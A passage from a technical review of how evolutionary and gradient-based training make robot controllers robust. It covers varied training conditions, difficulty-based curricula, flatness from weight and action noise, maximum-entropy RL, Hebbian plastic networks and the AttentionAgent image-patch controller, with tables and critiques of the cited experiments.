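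The comparison covered five evolutionary algorithms. CMA-ES, xNES and sNES maintain a probability distribution over the weights, as OpenAI-ES does, but also adjust the size of the random changes. Stochastic steady state (SSS) keeps a population of parents and replaces parents with offspring that outperform them. NEAT evolves the network's structure as well as its weights.

The 2018 preprint by Pagliuca and Nolfi gives the following averages over 40 runs, with 20 starting states per candidate and the same total number of trials for every run.

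| Algorithm | Starting states never change | Change every 100 generations | Change every 25 generations | Change every generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xNES | 0.521 | 0.536 | 0.555 | 0.567 |
| CMA-ES | 0.364 | 0.510 | 0.571 | 0.455 |
| sNES | 0.325 | 0.376 | 0.384 | 0.483 |
| SSS | 0.043 | 0.269 | 0.332 | 0.151 |
| NEAT | 0.174 | 0.191 | 0.174 | 0.166 |

Every algorithm except NEAT did significantly better when the starting states varied than when they were fixed. With 20 fixed starting states, evolution could fit controllers to those cases, much as a controller can overfit a small sample of randomized simulators. Fixing the states lowered SSS's performance most, and its controllers balanced the poles for an average of only 43 of the 1,000 retest steps.

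All five algorithms' scores are probably slightly too high, because the same 500 retest episodes were apparently used both to choose the best controller and to measure its performance.

Pagliuca and Nolfi also varied the number of starting states per candidate, drawing new ones every generation. With xNES, the average score was 0.087 with one starting state, 0.508 with ten and 0.605 with 50. It fell to 0.517 with 1,000, because testing each candidate from more starting states left fewer trials for further generations. They concluded that about 50 starting states were enough for any of the algorithms on this task.

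The score with one starting state was very low even though all candidates in a generation shared that state. Some candidates must have suited a particular starting state without being good in general. If the starting state had added the same amount to every score, sharing it would have cancelled the noise, and one trial would have been enough. Shared conditions make the comparison fair, but testing whether a candidate is robust still requires several conditions.

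Earlier work succeeded with fewer trials because its training conditions varied less. Salimans and colleagues evolved walking controllers with one trial per evaluation, but Pagliuca and Nolfi note that only the starting posture varied, and only slightly.

The choice of algorithm mattered at least as much as the training conditions. At their best settings, xNES and CMA-ES significantly outperformed the other three algorithms. Pagliuca and Nolfi think algorithms that estimate a gradient do well partly because they combine information from successive generations, so their estimate averages over many conditions. SSS, one of the three outperformed, had been chosen for its strong results on easier versions of the task, so a ranking from one level of difficulty may not hold at another. Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi had already found in *Maximizing adaptive power in neuroevolution* (2018) that robust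 pole balancing depended on both varied conditions and how strongly the algorithm favoured high scores.

The method also worked in a racing simulator, where the car started from random points on one track. With only three starts per evaluation, the best evolved driver scored 5,078, against 4,659 for the best human-designed driver in the simulator's collection. The human-designed driver had a full description of the track, while the evolved network used information only about the car and the nearby road. Neither result measures performance on other tracks.

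All these experiments optimized the average score, which can be high even if a controller fails completely in rare conditions. Pagliuca and Nolfi mention optimizing the worst score instead, but did not test it.

### How long each set of conditions should last

Changing the conditions every generation exposes a population to the most variety, but a candidate that did well in one generation may do badly in the next for reasons unrelated to its general ability. *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions* (Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi, 2017) found that slower change worked better for a simple evolutionary algorithm that keeps its best parents.

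Their cart also had to balance two poles, but on a surface whose slope and friction varied. The network received both values as inputs, so it did not have to infer them. After evolution, each controller was tested on 1,000 new combinations of slope, friction and starting state from the training ranges. The table gives the best average score for each schedule after tuning the mutation rate, selection pressure and number of trials.

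| When conditions changed | Trials per candidate | Score out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 200 | 658.7 |
| Every generation | 25 | 709.5 |
| Every 100 generations | 25 | 760.2 |

In tests with 30 runs per schedule, changing the conditions every 100 generations worked significantly better than both alternatives. Intervals from 10 to 200 generations gave similar results. When the conditions did not change between generations, even 200 trials per candidate could not make up for the lack of variety.

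Saved computation could explain part of the benefit, because the algorithm did not have to retest parents until the conditions changed. But it cannot explain all of the benefit, which remained when every run had 5,000 generations.

Milano and colleagues tested two other explanations. One was that populations eventually meet conditions that are especially helpful for learning. They copied evolving populations into 100 different sets of conditions and continued evolution for 500 generations. Early in evolution, performance rose by similar amounts in all 100 sets, so there was no sign that any set was especially helpful.

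The other explanation was that new conditions promote change, but must last long enough for selection to build on it. The controllers' genes and behaviour changed fastest when conditions changed every 100 generations, and populations that changed faster tended to perform better (correlations of about 0.5). This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a more successful search could also produce more change.

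Pagliuca and Nolfi found that the best rate of change in training conditions depended on the algorithm. Slower change was best for SSS and CMA-ES, but sNES did best when the conditions changed every generation, and xNES did at least as well with that schedule as with any other. CMA-ES and xNES are closely related, so the type of algorithm is unlikely to be a reliable guide to which schedule works best.

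### Choosing conditions by difficulty

Candidates can also face different conditions that are equally difficult overall. Milano and Nolfi (2021), in *Automated curriculum learning for embodied agents a neuroevolutionary approach*, added this to OpenAI-ES. Their method works as follows:

1. For the first tenth of the run, draw conditions at random and record how well candidates do in each.
2. Estimate the difficulty of each condition from the last five scores in it, rescaled to run from 0 (hardest) to 1 (easiest).
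3. Divide this scale into as many intervals as there are trials per candidate.
4. For each candidate, draw one condition at random from each interval, and keep updating the difficulty estimates.

With equal intervals, every candidate gets a similar mixture of easy and hard conditions, which reduces the effect of luck on its score without making training harder overall. Narrowing the intervals for hard conditions gives those conditions more of the trials. With ten trials and squared boundaries, the intervals end at 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 0.16, 0.25 and so on up to 1, so half of a candidate's trials come from conditions in which recent scores were in the lowest quarter of the range.

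Milano and Nolfi tried this on the two-pole task and on a simulated two-legged robot that had to cross stumps, stairs and holes. They ran each version ten times and tested the controllers on conditions drawn at random from the training distribution.

On the pole task, equal intervals significantly outperformed standard OpenAI-ES (p < 0.01), which isolates the benefit of giving candidates similar overall difficulty. Favouring hard conditions helped further (p < 0.001), and cubed boundaries gave the best results. On the walking task, favouring hard conditions significantly outperformed both the standard method and equal intervals (p < 0.01), but Milano and Nolfi do not report a significant gain from equal intervals alone. Cubed boundaries also improved a steady-state algorithm on both tasks, so the benefit is not specific to OpenAI-ES.

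Keeping a separate difficulty estimate for every condition becomes impractical when many properties vary. The pole task had six varying properties with five possible values each, or 15,625 combinations. Ten such properties would give almost 10 million, and most conditions would never get enough trials for a reliable estimate. Milano and Nolfi propose training a neural network to predict the difficulty of conditions that no candidate has faced. This network would work much like PPO's value function, except that the evolutionary algorithm would use its predictions to choose trials rather than to correct their scores.

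## Robustness from noise in weights and noise in actions

Designers add variation to the simulator, such as random starting positions and slippery floors. The optimizers also add noise, OpenAI-ES to the controller's weights and PPO to its commands, so each method favours controllers that tolerate the kind of noise it adds. It is less clear whether that tolerance helps when the robot is heavier or the floor more slippery than in training.

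### What an evolution strategy maximizes

Let $f(\theta)$ be the expected score of a controller with weights $\theta$. OpenAI-ES maximizes the average of $f$ over the cloud of changed controllers around $\theta$:

$$J_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\big]$$

For small changes, the score of a changed controller is approximately

$$f(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\approx f(\theta)+\sigma\,\epsilon^{\top}\nabla f(\theta)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\epsilon^{\top}H\,\epsilon$$

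where $\nabla f$ is the slope and the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the score curves. The random numbers in $\epsilon$ average zero, so the slope term disappears when we take the average. The product of two different entries of $\epsilon$ also averages zero, while the square of each entry averages 1. Only the diagonal of $H$ remains, and its sum is the trace:

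$$J_\sigma(\theta)\approx f(\theta)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}H(\theta)$$

At a peak the score curves downwards, so the trace is negative, and more negative at sharper peaks. The evolution strategy therefore favours flatter regions, even at a somewhat lower score.

A simple example has a single weight and two peaks, each shaped like a normal curve. After smoothing, a peak of height $h$ and width $w$ has height $h\,w/\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}$ at its centre.

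| Weight noise σ | Narrow peak (height 10, width 0.05) | Broad peak (height 7, width 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 7.00 |
| 0.02 | 9.28 | 6.98 |
| 0.1 | 4.47 | 6.64 |

The broad peak is better at σ = 0.1, but the narrow peak is better at σ = 0.02. The switch occurs at about σ = 0.053, close to the width of the narrow peak. The Hessian formula is accurate only when σ is below that scale. For the narrow peak, it gives 9.2 at σ = 0.02, which is nearly right, but −10 at σ = 0.1.

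OpenAI-ES keeps σ fixed, so it can reduce the loss only by moving to a flatter region. CMA-ES and xNES adjust σ, so they could shrink it and settle on the narrow peak. This argument therefore does not apply to all evolution strategies.

### Test landscapes with two variables

In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018) compared this behaviour with ordinary slope-following. They designed five landscapes in which two numbers determine the score, and ran an evolution strategy and a finite-difference method on each. The finite-difference method measures the slope at a single point with tiny steps.

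| Landscape | Evolution strategy with large noise | Finite differences |
|---|---|---|
| High ground around a hole where the score is zero | Centres itself in the hole (σ = 0.16) | Stops at the edge of the hole |
| Path that narrows as the score rises | Stops early (σ = 0.12) | Follows the path to the end |
| Row of small peaks leading to a high one | Passes over them to the highest (σ = 0.16) | Stops on the first |
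| Slope with a zero-score gap and higher ground beyond | Crosses the gap (σ = 0.18) | Stops at the gap |
| The same slope with nothing beyond the edge | Stays on the high ground | Stops at the edge |

With σ = 0.002, the evolution strategy behaved like finite differences on the landscapes with the hole and the small peaks. Finite differences crossed the gap when given enough momentum, which kept them moving in earlier directions. But momentum also carried them over the cliff, whereas the evolution strategy sampled the far side and crossed only when those samples scored well.

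The hole shows a risk of optimizing an average. Most controllers in the cloud score well there, but the one at the centre scores zero, and engineers usually deploy that one.

### Humanoids with altered weights

Lehman and colleagues tested whether the same preference appears in a large network. They trained a simulated humanoid to walk using OpenAI-ES, a genetic algorithm and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a gradient method that, like PPO, limits the size of its updates. All three used the same network of about 167,000 weights. To compare controllers of similar quality, the team chose ones that scored about 6,000. OpenAI-ES needed a million trials to reach that score, and the genetic algorithm needed more than 62 million.

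They tested ten controllers from each method as follows:

1. Run the unchanged controller 1,000 times and average its score.
2. Make 1,000 copies and add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight.
3. Run each copy 100 times and average its score.
4. Divide the median copy's score by the unchanged controller's score.

A ratio of 0.5 means that the typical copy walks half as well as the original. The OpenAI-ES controllers had significantly higher ratios than those from the other two methods (p < 0.01). The genetic algorithm's controllers were the least robust. TRPO's did better even when the genetic algorithm's controllers faced only the noise used in their own evolution, which was about a ninth as large.

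The two evolutionary methods came first and last in this order, so it does not separate evolution from gradient training. The genetic algorithm scores a controller only with its exact weights, so the controller can win without tolerating further mutation. Lehman and colleagues note that evolutionary algorithms can favour robust solutions as a side effect if mutation rates are high and the best candidates do not survive unchanged.

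The test suited OpenAI-ES, which had trained with the same weight noise of 0.02. TRPO never changes weights at random during training, so its objective does not reward tolerance of such changes. The noise also had the same absolute size for every controller. If one method produced larger weights, the noise would change them proportionally less, and its controllers could look more robust for that reason alone.

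The experiment changed the weights but kept the robot's body, the floor and the physics as they were in training. Lehman and colleagues thought these controllers might also tolerate noise in the environment, but left the question open.

### When a weight change resembles a change in the world

A broad peak in simulation may help a controller transfer to reality. Suppose moving from simulation to reality shifts both peaks in the earlier example by 0.1 while each controller's weight stays the same. The controller on the narrow peak drops from 10 to 1.4, and the one on the broad peak drops from 7 to 6.6. But a real change could also lower or remove the broad peak, and flatness in simulation doesn't protect against that.

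Some faults have the same effect as a weight change. If the last layer computes each command as a weighted sum, motors that respond 10% too weakly have the same effect as last-layer weights that are 10% too small. A constant sensor error can have the same effect as a change in the first layer's bias weights. But in a network without memory, changing the weights generally can't reproduce a delay between command and movement.

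Even for a weak motor, surviving random weight noise is limited evidence that a controller will work. Noise of 0.02 in each of 167,000 weights moves the weight vector a distance of about $0.02\sqrt{167{,}000}\approx 8.2$, but typically only 0.02 along any one direction chosen in advance. If the last layer's weights form a vector of length 5, a 10% weakening shifts them by 0.5 in one direction. That is 25 times as far as the noise typically moves them in that direction, so a controller could survive thousands of random changes and still fail with the weak motor.

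### Adding weight noise to a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm can also favor flat peaks if it adds noise to the weights before each trial. Stanton tested this idea in *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*. The name refers to the randomness in an organism's development from its genes. The genome stores one set of weights. Each time the program builds a controller, it adds normally distributed noise to a copy of those weights and leaves the genome unchanged. A genome therefore gets a high average score only if many slightly different controllers built from it work well.

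Stanton evolved a simulated four-legged robot that had to climb over a wall and reach a target. The small network had 12 hidden neurons, and each condition had 20 runs of 5,000 generations. The main noise setting had a variance of 0.1. This is a standard deviation of about 0.32, much larger than the standard deviation of 0.02 in OpenAI-ES. The networks' initial weights lay between −1 and 1.

When the wall's height changed at random every generation, evolution with weight noise produced better climbers than evolution without it. If one test trial was picked at random from each group, the controller evolved with noise did better about 75% of the time. The best results came from evolving with weight noise and then switching it off for the test. Controllers evolved without noise did worst when Stanton added it only in the test.

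Friction had stayed at 2.0 throughout evolution. Stanton then tested the controllers with friction that varied from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Controllers evolved without weight noise performed significantly worse than before, while those evolved with it showed no significant change.

The clearest comparison comes from runs in which the wall's height rose and fell in a regular cycle. In these runs, the groups with and without weight noise performed equally well at the usual friction. Varied friction harmed only the group without weight noise, whose trials under varied friction beat its trials at the usual friction 39% of the time (50% would mean no change). Better climbing in general cannot explain this result, so it supports a link between tolerating weight changes and tolerating changed physics.

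The p-values overstate the support. Some are below $10^{-100}$, which comparing 20 runs with 20 others cannot produce, so the tests must have treated trials of the same controller as independent. Stanton also used only one robot and varied only one property, friction, as a stand-in for the reality gap. No controller ran on a real robot.

### Finding flat peaks by gradient

Gradient methods can look for flat places too. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, combined PPO with Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM), a technique from supervised learning. Each update works as follows:

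1. Compute the gradient of PPO's objective at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that makes the objective worse fastest.
3. Compute a second gradient there.
4. Go back to the original weights and update them with the second gradient.

OpenAI-ES averages over random directions, whereas SAM searches for the worst one. SAM therefore avoids the weakness shown in the weak-motor example, where only one direction among thousands is harmful. But SAM's steps are very short. Lee and Yoon used a total distance of 0.008 or 0.01, and training became unstable on one of their robots at 0.05.

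They also offer a proof that flatness leads to robustness. Suppose the return stays exactly the same for every weight change $\epsilon$ of length up to $E$. Such a change shifts the controller's preferred command in state s by approximately

$$\delta(s)\approx J(s)\,\epsilon$$

where the Jacobian $J(s)$ contains the sensitivity of the command to each weight. Since the weight change leaves the return unchanged, this shift of the commands does so too. Lee and Yoon conclude that the controller tolerates shifts up to a size $\Delta$, with $\Delta\le\lVert J\rVert E$ plus a small correction.

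The proof doesn't fully support this conclusion because it applies only to shifts that some weight change can produce. If the robot visits exactly the same state twice, a weight change shifts both commands in the same way, but real disturbances could push the first to the left and the second to the right. The inequality also sets an upper limit on $\Delta$, but guaranteeing robustness would require a lower limit. The proof also assumes an exactly constant return, which is unrealistic. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead allows the return to fall by a set amount. For changes in physics, Lee and Yoon give only an informal argument.

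Their experiments are more informative. They trained PPO with and without SAM on three simulated robots under normal conditions, using the same settings and five runs for each method. The table shows each method's return in three altered conditions as a percentage of its return under normal conditions.

| Change after training | HalfCheetah: PPO | With SAM | Hopper: PPO | With SAM | Walker2d: PPO | With SAM |
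|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.2 in the commands | 31% | 76% | 46% | 61% | 12% | 40% |
| Torso 20% heavier | 80% | 95% | 48% | 100% | 16% | 102% |
| Friction 12% lower | 101% | 100% | 51% | 78% | 95% | 101% |

PPO with SAM usually kept more of its return, often much more. It also scored higher before the change, by roughly 1,700 points on HalfCheetah, so some of its advantage may come from better training in general.

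Flatness is a plausible cause of the robustness, but the gains in robustness do not closely match the measured reductions in curvature. SAM reduced the sharpest curvature from about 15,200 to 276 on HalfCheetah and from about 7,200 to 272 on Walker2d. On Hopper, the curvature fell only from 131 to 81, yet SAM completely removed the loss of return caused by a heavier torso. A gradient method that trained against an adversary also kept at least 92% of its return with the heavier torso on all three robots, so SAM is not the only way to get this kind of robustness. Lee and Yoon report further tests with TRPO, but the scores for plain TRPO under changed mass and friction are identical to PPO's, so those scores cannot count as independent confirmation.

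The experiments still show that a gradient-trained controller's performance does not have to drop sharply when its weights change slightly. How well a controller tolerates such changes depends heavily on whether training includes them, and both evolutionary and gradient-based methods can include them.

### Noise in the commands

PPO's objective is also an average over noise, because the controller draws its commands at random. If a slightly wrong command makes the robot fall, that command's low return counts against the controller during training. Unlike weight noise, this noise changes at every step, so errors partly cancel. Over 100 steps, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 typically average only about 0.02, whereas a change in the weights lasts for the whole trial. Another difference is that PPO can learn to reduce its noise as training continues, and the controller then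 no longer has to tolerate large errors. That may be why the plain PPO controllers in Lee and Yoon's test lost between 54% and 88% of their return when their commands became noisy again.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning prevents the noise from disappearing by rewarding randomness directly. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R_t+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

where the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how spread out the controller's choice of commands is, and $\alpha$ sets how much this counts. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that such training can guarantee a minimum return under a range of altered dynamics, even if an adversary chooses the worst case in that range. The range is larger for controllers with more entropy.

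The guarantee covers the return for a reward $R$ only if training uses a more pessimistic reward, which includes the logarithm of $R$ and a term for the randomness of the environment. The randomness term can be hard to calculate unless the environment is equally random everywhere. The proof therefore does not show that ordinary maximum-entropy training protects the return for the reward it trains on.

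Eysenbach and Levine used simulations to compare soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy method, with TD3, which trains a controller that always gives the same command in the same state. When a robot arm had to push a puck to a goal, the TD3 controller always took the same route and almost always hit an obstacle that appeared only in the test. The maximum-entropy controller varied its route and often got past. On a peg-insertion task, an optimizer searched for the most harmful shift of the hole. Both controllers succeeded almost every time when the shifts were small, but only the maximum-entropy controller could handle shifts of 1.5 or 2 cm. Both failed at larger shifts.

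When the team moved the puck during a trial, only the controller trained with the largest entropy weight $\alpha$ coped with larger disturbances. Adding random noise to TD3's finished controller was not a good substitute for maximum-entropy training. In a navigation task, the noise could get the controller around a new obstacle, but it also pushed the controller into areas with a heavy penalty. The maximum-entropy controller had learned to be precise near those areas and more random elsewhere.

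Part of this robustness depends on the controller keeping some randomness in its actions after training. A controller that varies its actions gets past an unexpected obstacle because some of the routes it takes happen to be clear. An engineer who removes the randomness to make movement smoother may lose this benefit.

Randomness early in training can also help after it ends. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) trained PPO to control two chaotic systems, with five levels of entropy bonus and ten controllers per level. The bonus faded to zero in the first quarter of training, so all the controllers had the same objective from then on. In tests with noisy sensors, a larger bonus led to smaller losses on one system. On the other system, increasing the bonus helped only up to a point and then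 did harm.

The more robust controllers also tended to have lower Fisher information, which measures how strongly a weight change alters the probabilities of commands. This could connect action noise to flatness, but the evidence is indirect, because the Fisher information of normally distributed commands falls when the commands are more random, even if their average is just as sensitive to the weights.

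### Simple strategies that action noise rules out

Action noise also changes which strategies a method can find. Milano and Nolfi compared OpenAI-ES and PPO on two Atari games, running each experiment five times. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and in Centipede, the player shoots at an approaching insect. In both games, OpenAI-ES moved the player to a particular position and kept it there. PPO moved the player around much more, and in Breakout it learned to intercept the ball from different places.

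Milano and Nolfi argue that PPO cannot adopt a strategy of staying in one place because its random commands keep moving the player. In Centipede, staying in place was the better strategy, and OpenAI-ES outperformed PPO. In Breakout, staying in place prevented further improvement, and PPO did better.

The fixed strategy shows how a controller can tolerate weight changes but not action noise. If the network gives the command to stay still a much higher value than any other, small changes to the weights leave that command the highest, and the player does not move. But a few random commands would take the player to positions for which the network may have learned no useful response, since selection under weight noise does not favor learning one.

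Milano and Nolfi did not run OpenAI-ES with action noise on the Atari games, so these results do not separate the effect of the noise from the other differences between the methods. They did test it on three simulated walking robots. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 significantly improved the results of OpenAI-ES on two robots and made no significant difference on the third. Noise like PPO's, whose standard deviation starts close to 1.0, significantly worsened the results on all three. An evolution strategy can therefore benefit from a little action noise, but PPO can learn with far more. One likely reason is that large action noise makes a trial's total score depend more on luck, which had also hindered OpenAI-ES in Slime Volley.

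## Evolved networks that adapt or filter their input during use

Training with noise can make a controller more tolerant, but the finished network still has fixed weights and uses all its inputs. Many of the evolved controllers reported to work well in unfamiliar conditions are built differently. Some change their own weights while the robot moves, and AttentionAgent reduces each image to the positions of ten small patches. Their success in new conditions could come from their design, the evolutionary method that trained them, or both.

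### A learning rule for every connection

In 1949 Donald Hebb proposed that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active together. A Hebbian network uses a rule of this kind to change its weights during a trial. Evolution chooses the rules, and the weights start each trial at random values. Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, gave every connection its own version of the rule

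$$\Delta w_{ij}=\eta\,(A\,o_i o_j+B\,o_i+C\,o_j+D)$$

where $o_i$ is the activity of the neuron at the start of the connection, $o_j$ the activity of the neuron at its end, and η the learning rate. The five numbers A, B, C, D and η stay the same after evolution, while the weight changes at every time step.

Suppose a connection runs from a foot's contact sensor (1 on the ground, 0 in the air) to a motor neuron. Its rule has η = 0.1, A = 3, B = −1, C = 1 and D = −0.5, and its weight starts at 0.05. In the first step the foot is on the ground and the motor neuron's activity is 0.5, so the weight changes by

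$$0.1\,(3\times 0.5-1+0.5-0.5)=0.05$$

and rises to 0.10. The table follows it for two more steps and shows what would happen if damage kept the foot in the air.

| Step | Motor neuron's activity | Contact, intact leg | Weight, intact leg | Contact, damaged leg | Weight, damaged leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | −0.02 |

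The same rule leads to different weights in the two bodies, although the network receives no score and no information about the damage. In a real network, the changed weight would also affect the motor neuron, and so the next update. Evolution favours rules whose weight changes helped during training, but those changes may not help with an unfamiliar fault. Tests of such networks measure adaptation during use, although papers often call them zero-shot because nobody retrains the networks.

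### Wheeled robots in changed surroundings

Floreano and Urzelai evolved Hebbian rules for a small wheeled robot in 2000. Urzelai and Floreano (2001), in *Evolution of Adaptive Synapses*, then tested how well the resulting controllers coped with change. A Khepera robot had to drive to one end of an arena to switch on a lamp at the other end, then go to the lamp and stay under it. Its fitness was the share of a 50-second trial that it spent under the lit lamp.

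The network had 12 neurons and 144 connections. For each neuron, evolution chose one of four Hebbian rules and a learning rate for all connections into it. The main baseline was the same network with fixed weights, and a second added random noise to the weights at every step. The same genetic algorithm evolved all three in simulation, with ten runs each. The best plastic controllers (those with Hebbian rules) scored about 0.6, and the best fixed ones about 0.5. Noisy weights gave much worse results, so random change alone does not explain the benefit.

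Urzelai and Floreano then stopped evolution and changed the conditions in four ways:

- Darker walls. These reflect less infrared light, so the robot detects them later. One typical plastic controller averaged 0.47 with the original white walls, and 0.40 and 0.33 with the two darker colours. A typical fixed controller fell from 0.36 to zero.
- The real Khepera. Plastic controllers sometimes circled the lit area without stopping. Fixed ones got stuck against walls or could not approach the light.
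- A different robot. The Koala is 32 cm long and has six wheels and longer-range infrared sensors. A plastic controller evolved for the Khepera averaged 0.32 on it, compared with 0.07 for a fixed one.
- A new layout. With the switch and the lamp in random positions, plastic controllers lost about 25% of their fitness and fixed ones about 65%.

In all four tests, the plastic controllers lost significantly less than the fixed ones. *Evolution of Plastic Control Networks*, published the same year, also reports that plastic controllers adapt within a few seconds, including after transfer from simulation to physical robots.

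Urzelai and Floreano tested whether the weight changes mattered by freezing one controller's weights at random values, at their maximum, or at the averages recorded during a normal run. The controller never completed the task with frozen weights. In normal use, its weights shifted when the lamp came on and again when the robot reached it. Plasticity therefore helped the robot switch from one part of the task to the next, as well as adjust to a new body or arena.

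The evolutionary search was harder for the fixed baseline network, which took 720 bits to describe, compared with 60 for the plastic one. The fixed controllers already performed worse in the original arena, where they drove in loops that depended on its geometry. Their later failure may therefore be partly due to poor evolved strategies.

### Leg damage in simulation

Najarro and Risi applied the idea to a simulated four-legged robot with 12,288 connections. OpenAI-ES optimized 61,440 numbers, five for each connection. For the baseline, the same evolution strategy optimized the weights of an identical network directly. Fitness was the average distance walked by an intact robot and by one with a damaged right front leg. A third robot, with a damaged left front leg, was used only for testing.

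| Condition | In training? | Distance, Hebbian | Distance, fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | Yes | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged | Yes | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged | No | 452 | 68 |

The Hebbian controller covered about a third less distance than the fixed one on the intact robot, but it still moved forward with the unfamiliar damage. The damage cut its distance by 57% and the fixed controller's by 96%. These figures come from the best controllers of a single evolutionary run. Results with the left front leg damaged varied widely among the Hebbian controllers, and Najarro and Risi do not know why some generalized and others did not.

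The weights reached useful values within 30 to 80 of a trial's 1,000 steps, and the robot could still walk if the weights then stopped changing. In this case plasticity worked like a short period of learning at the start of each trial. The controller also recovered within a few steps after Najarro and Risi set a third of its weights to zero.

### Plastic networks since 2025

Before 2025, real-world tests of evolved plasticity had mostly used simple wheeled robots. Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks*, tested it on a six-legged robot with 18 motorized joints, modelled on a dung beetle. They compared a Hebbian network with two others:

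- a fixed feedforward network, which has no memory, with the same layers;
- an LSTM, a recurrent network with memory cells, with about as many evolved numbers as the Hebbian network.

An evolution strategy trained all three on flat ground in simulation, with the same reward and five runs each. The Hebbian network divided the weights in each layer by the largest one after every update to keep them from growing out of control. Leung and colleagues did not randomize terrain, friction, mass, joint properties or damage.

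The Hebbian, feedforward and LSTM networks all learned to walk in simulation, where the LSTM scored slightly higher than the others. On the real robot, the fastest Hebbian controller walked at about 7 cm/s, while the feedforward and LSTM controllers barely moved in 20 seconds. This is strong evidence that plasticity can help a controller transfer from simulation to a real robot when training includes no physical variation. It does not show that plasticity works better than domain randomization, because none of the networks were trained with domain randomization.

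Leung and colleagues suspect that the LSTM overfitted because so few of its values could change during use. It had 120 changing values and about 22,700 evolved ones, while the Hebbian network had 4,352 and 21,760. Another possible reason is that the simulator's physics never varied in training, so the LSTM gained nothing from using its memory to identify the physics. Training varied somewhat for the Hebbian rules, which had to produce a walking network from new random weights in every trial. The LSTM's memory also started at random values, but that did not prevent overfitting. Leung and colleagues also cite Di Giuro and colleagues, who found that a gated recurrent network generalized best to unfamiliar bodies when training included domain randomization.

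A second Hebbian controller, trained for a gecko-like robot with 16 joints, moved it at about 12 cm/s on flat ground and 6 cm/s on uneven wooden blocks. The robot walked at about 5 cm/s with one leg locked and about 4 cm/s with both front legs locked. Leung and colleagues report no results for other networks on this robot, so these speeds do not show how much plasticity contributed.

They did not compare their method with PPO because they had designed the reward for an evolution strategy, and earlier work had found that rewards suited to one method can work poorly with the other. *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano, 2026) did compare evolved Hebbian networks with PPO, using a simulated four-legged robot. Training used an intact body and bodies with either front leg shortened, and testing used a body with a rear leg shortened. PPO scored significantly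 higher on the training bodies, but the Hebbian networks scored higher on the unseen damage.

The PPO controllers had fixed weights and default settings and trained for 1 billion time steps, while the Hebbian networks trained with OpenAI-ES for 6 billion. Because the optimizer, the kind of network and the amount of experience all differed, it is unclear from this result which of them helped with the rear legs.

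Dittrich and colleagues also evolved fixed-weight and recurrent networks, but for undamaged robots on standard tasks. On HalfCheetah, the best Hebbian network scored 7,390, compared with 4,450 for a recurrent network and about 3,500 for a fixed-weight network with as many evolved parameters. PPO, with its usual larger network, scored 9,640. Plasticity thus improved evolved controllers even when the robot did not change.

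Changing weights can help to produce the gait. When the weights changed at every step, they oscillated in time with the legs, and the robot stopped moving if the updates stopped. When updates were less frequent and used activity averaged over ten steps, the weights settled and the robot could walk without further changes. In the leg-damage test, the weights kept oscillating under both update schedules. The robot may therefore perform well with a damaged leg because its rhythm is flexible, without the network learning anything lasting about the damage.

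### A controller that uses ten image patches

Plastic networks respond to a change by altering their weights. A network can also be robust by filtering out the change before it reaches the part that chooses commands. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) introduced AttentionAgent, which is built on this principle, and tested it in two video games.

It processes each image as follows:

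1. Shrink the image to 96 × 96 pixels and cut it into 529 overlapping patches of 7 × 7 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each patch is a list of 147 numbers.
2. Compute how much importance each patch gives to every other patch, using two small matrices of evolved weights.
3. Add up the importance that each patch receives and keep the ten patches with the highest totals.
4. Pass only the positions of those ten patches to a small LSTM, which chooses the command.

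If the rows of X are the patches, the second step is

$$S=\operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{(XW_k)(XW_q)^{\top}}{\sqrt{147}}\right)$$

The matrices $W_k$ and $W_q$ reduce each patch to four numbers, and softmax turns each row into positive shares that add up to 1. With three patches, for instance, the rows might be (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The column totals are 1.8, 0.7 and 0.5, so the first patch is the most important.

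The LSTM receives 20 numbers and no colour information, so a new background colour can affect it only by changing which patches the network selects. The whole controller has 3,667 weights, few enough for CMA-ES to handle.

In the racing game, the car earns points for each new piece of track it reaches and loses 0.1 per time step. Tang and colleagues trained on the normal game, then changed the colours of the road and grass, added black bars at the sides of the screen, or put a red blob near the car. Each score averages 100 trials without retraining.

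| Controller | Normal game | New colours | Black bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent (CMA-ES) | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |
| Large network (genetic algorithm) | 859 | 442 | 675 | 833 |
| Convolutional network (PPO) | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |
| World model | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |

The world model first learned to compress and reconstruct images collected during random play, and a small controller then used the compressed version. The world model was also the only baseline in Doom, where the player dodges fireballs and scores a point for each time step survived.

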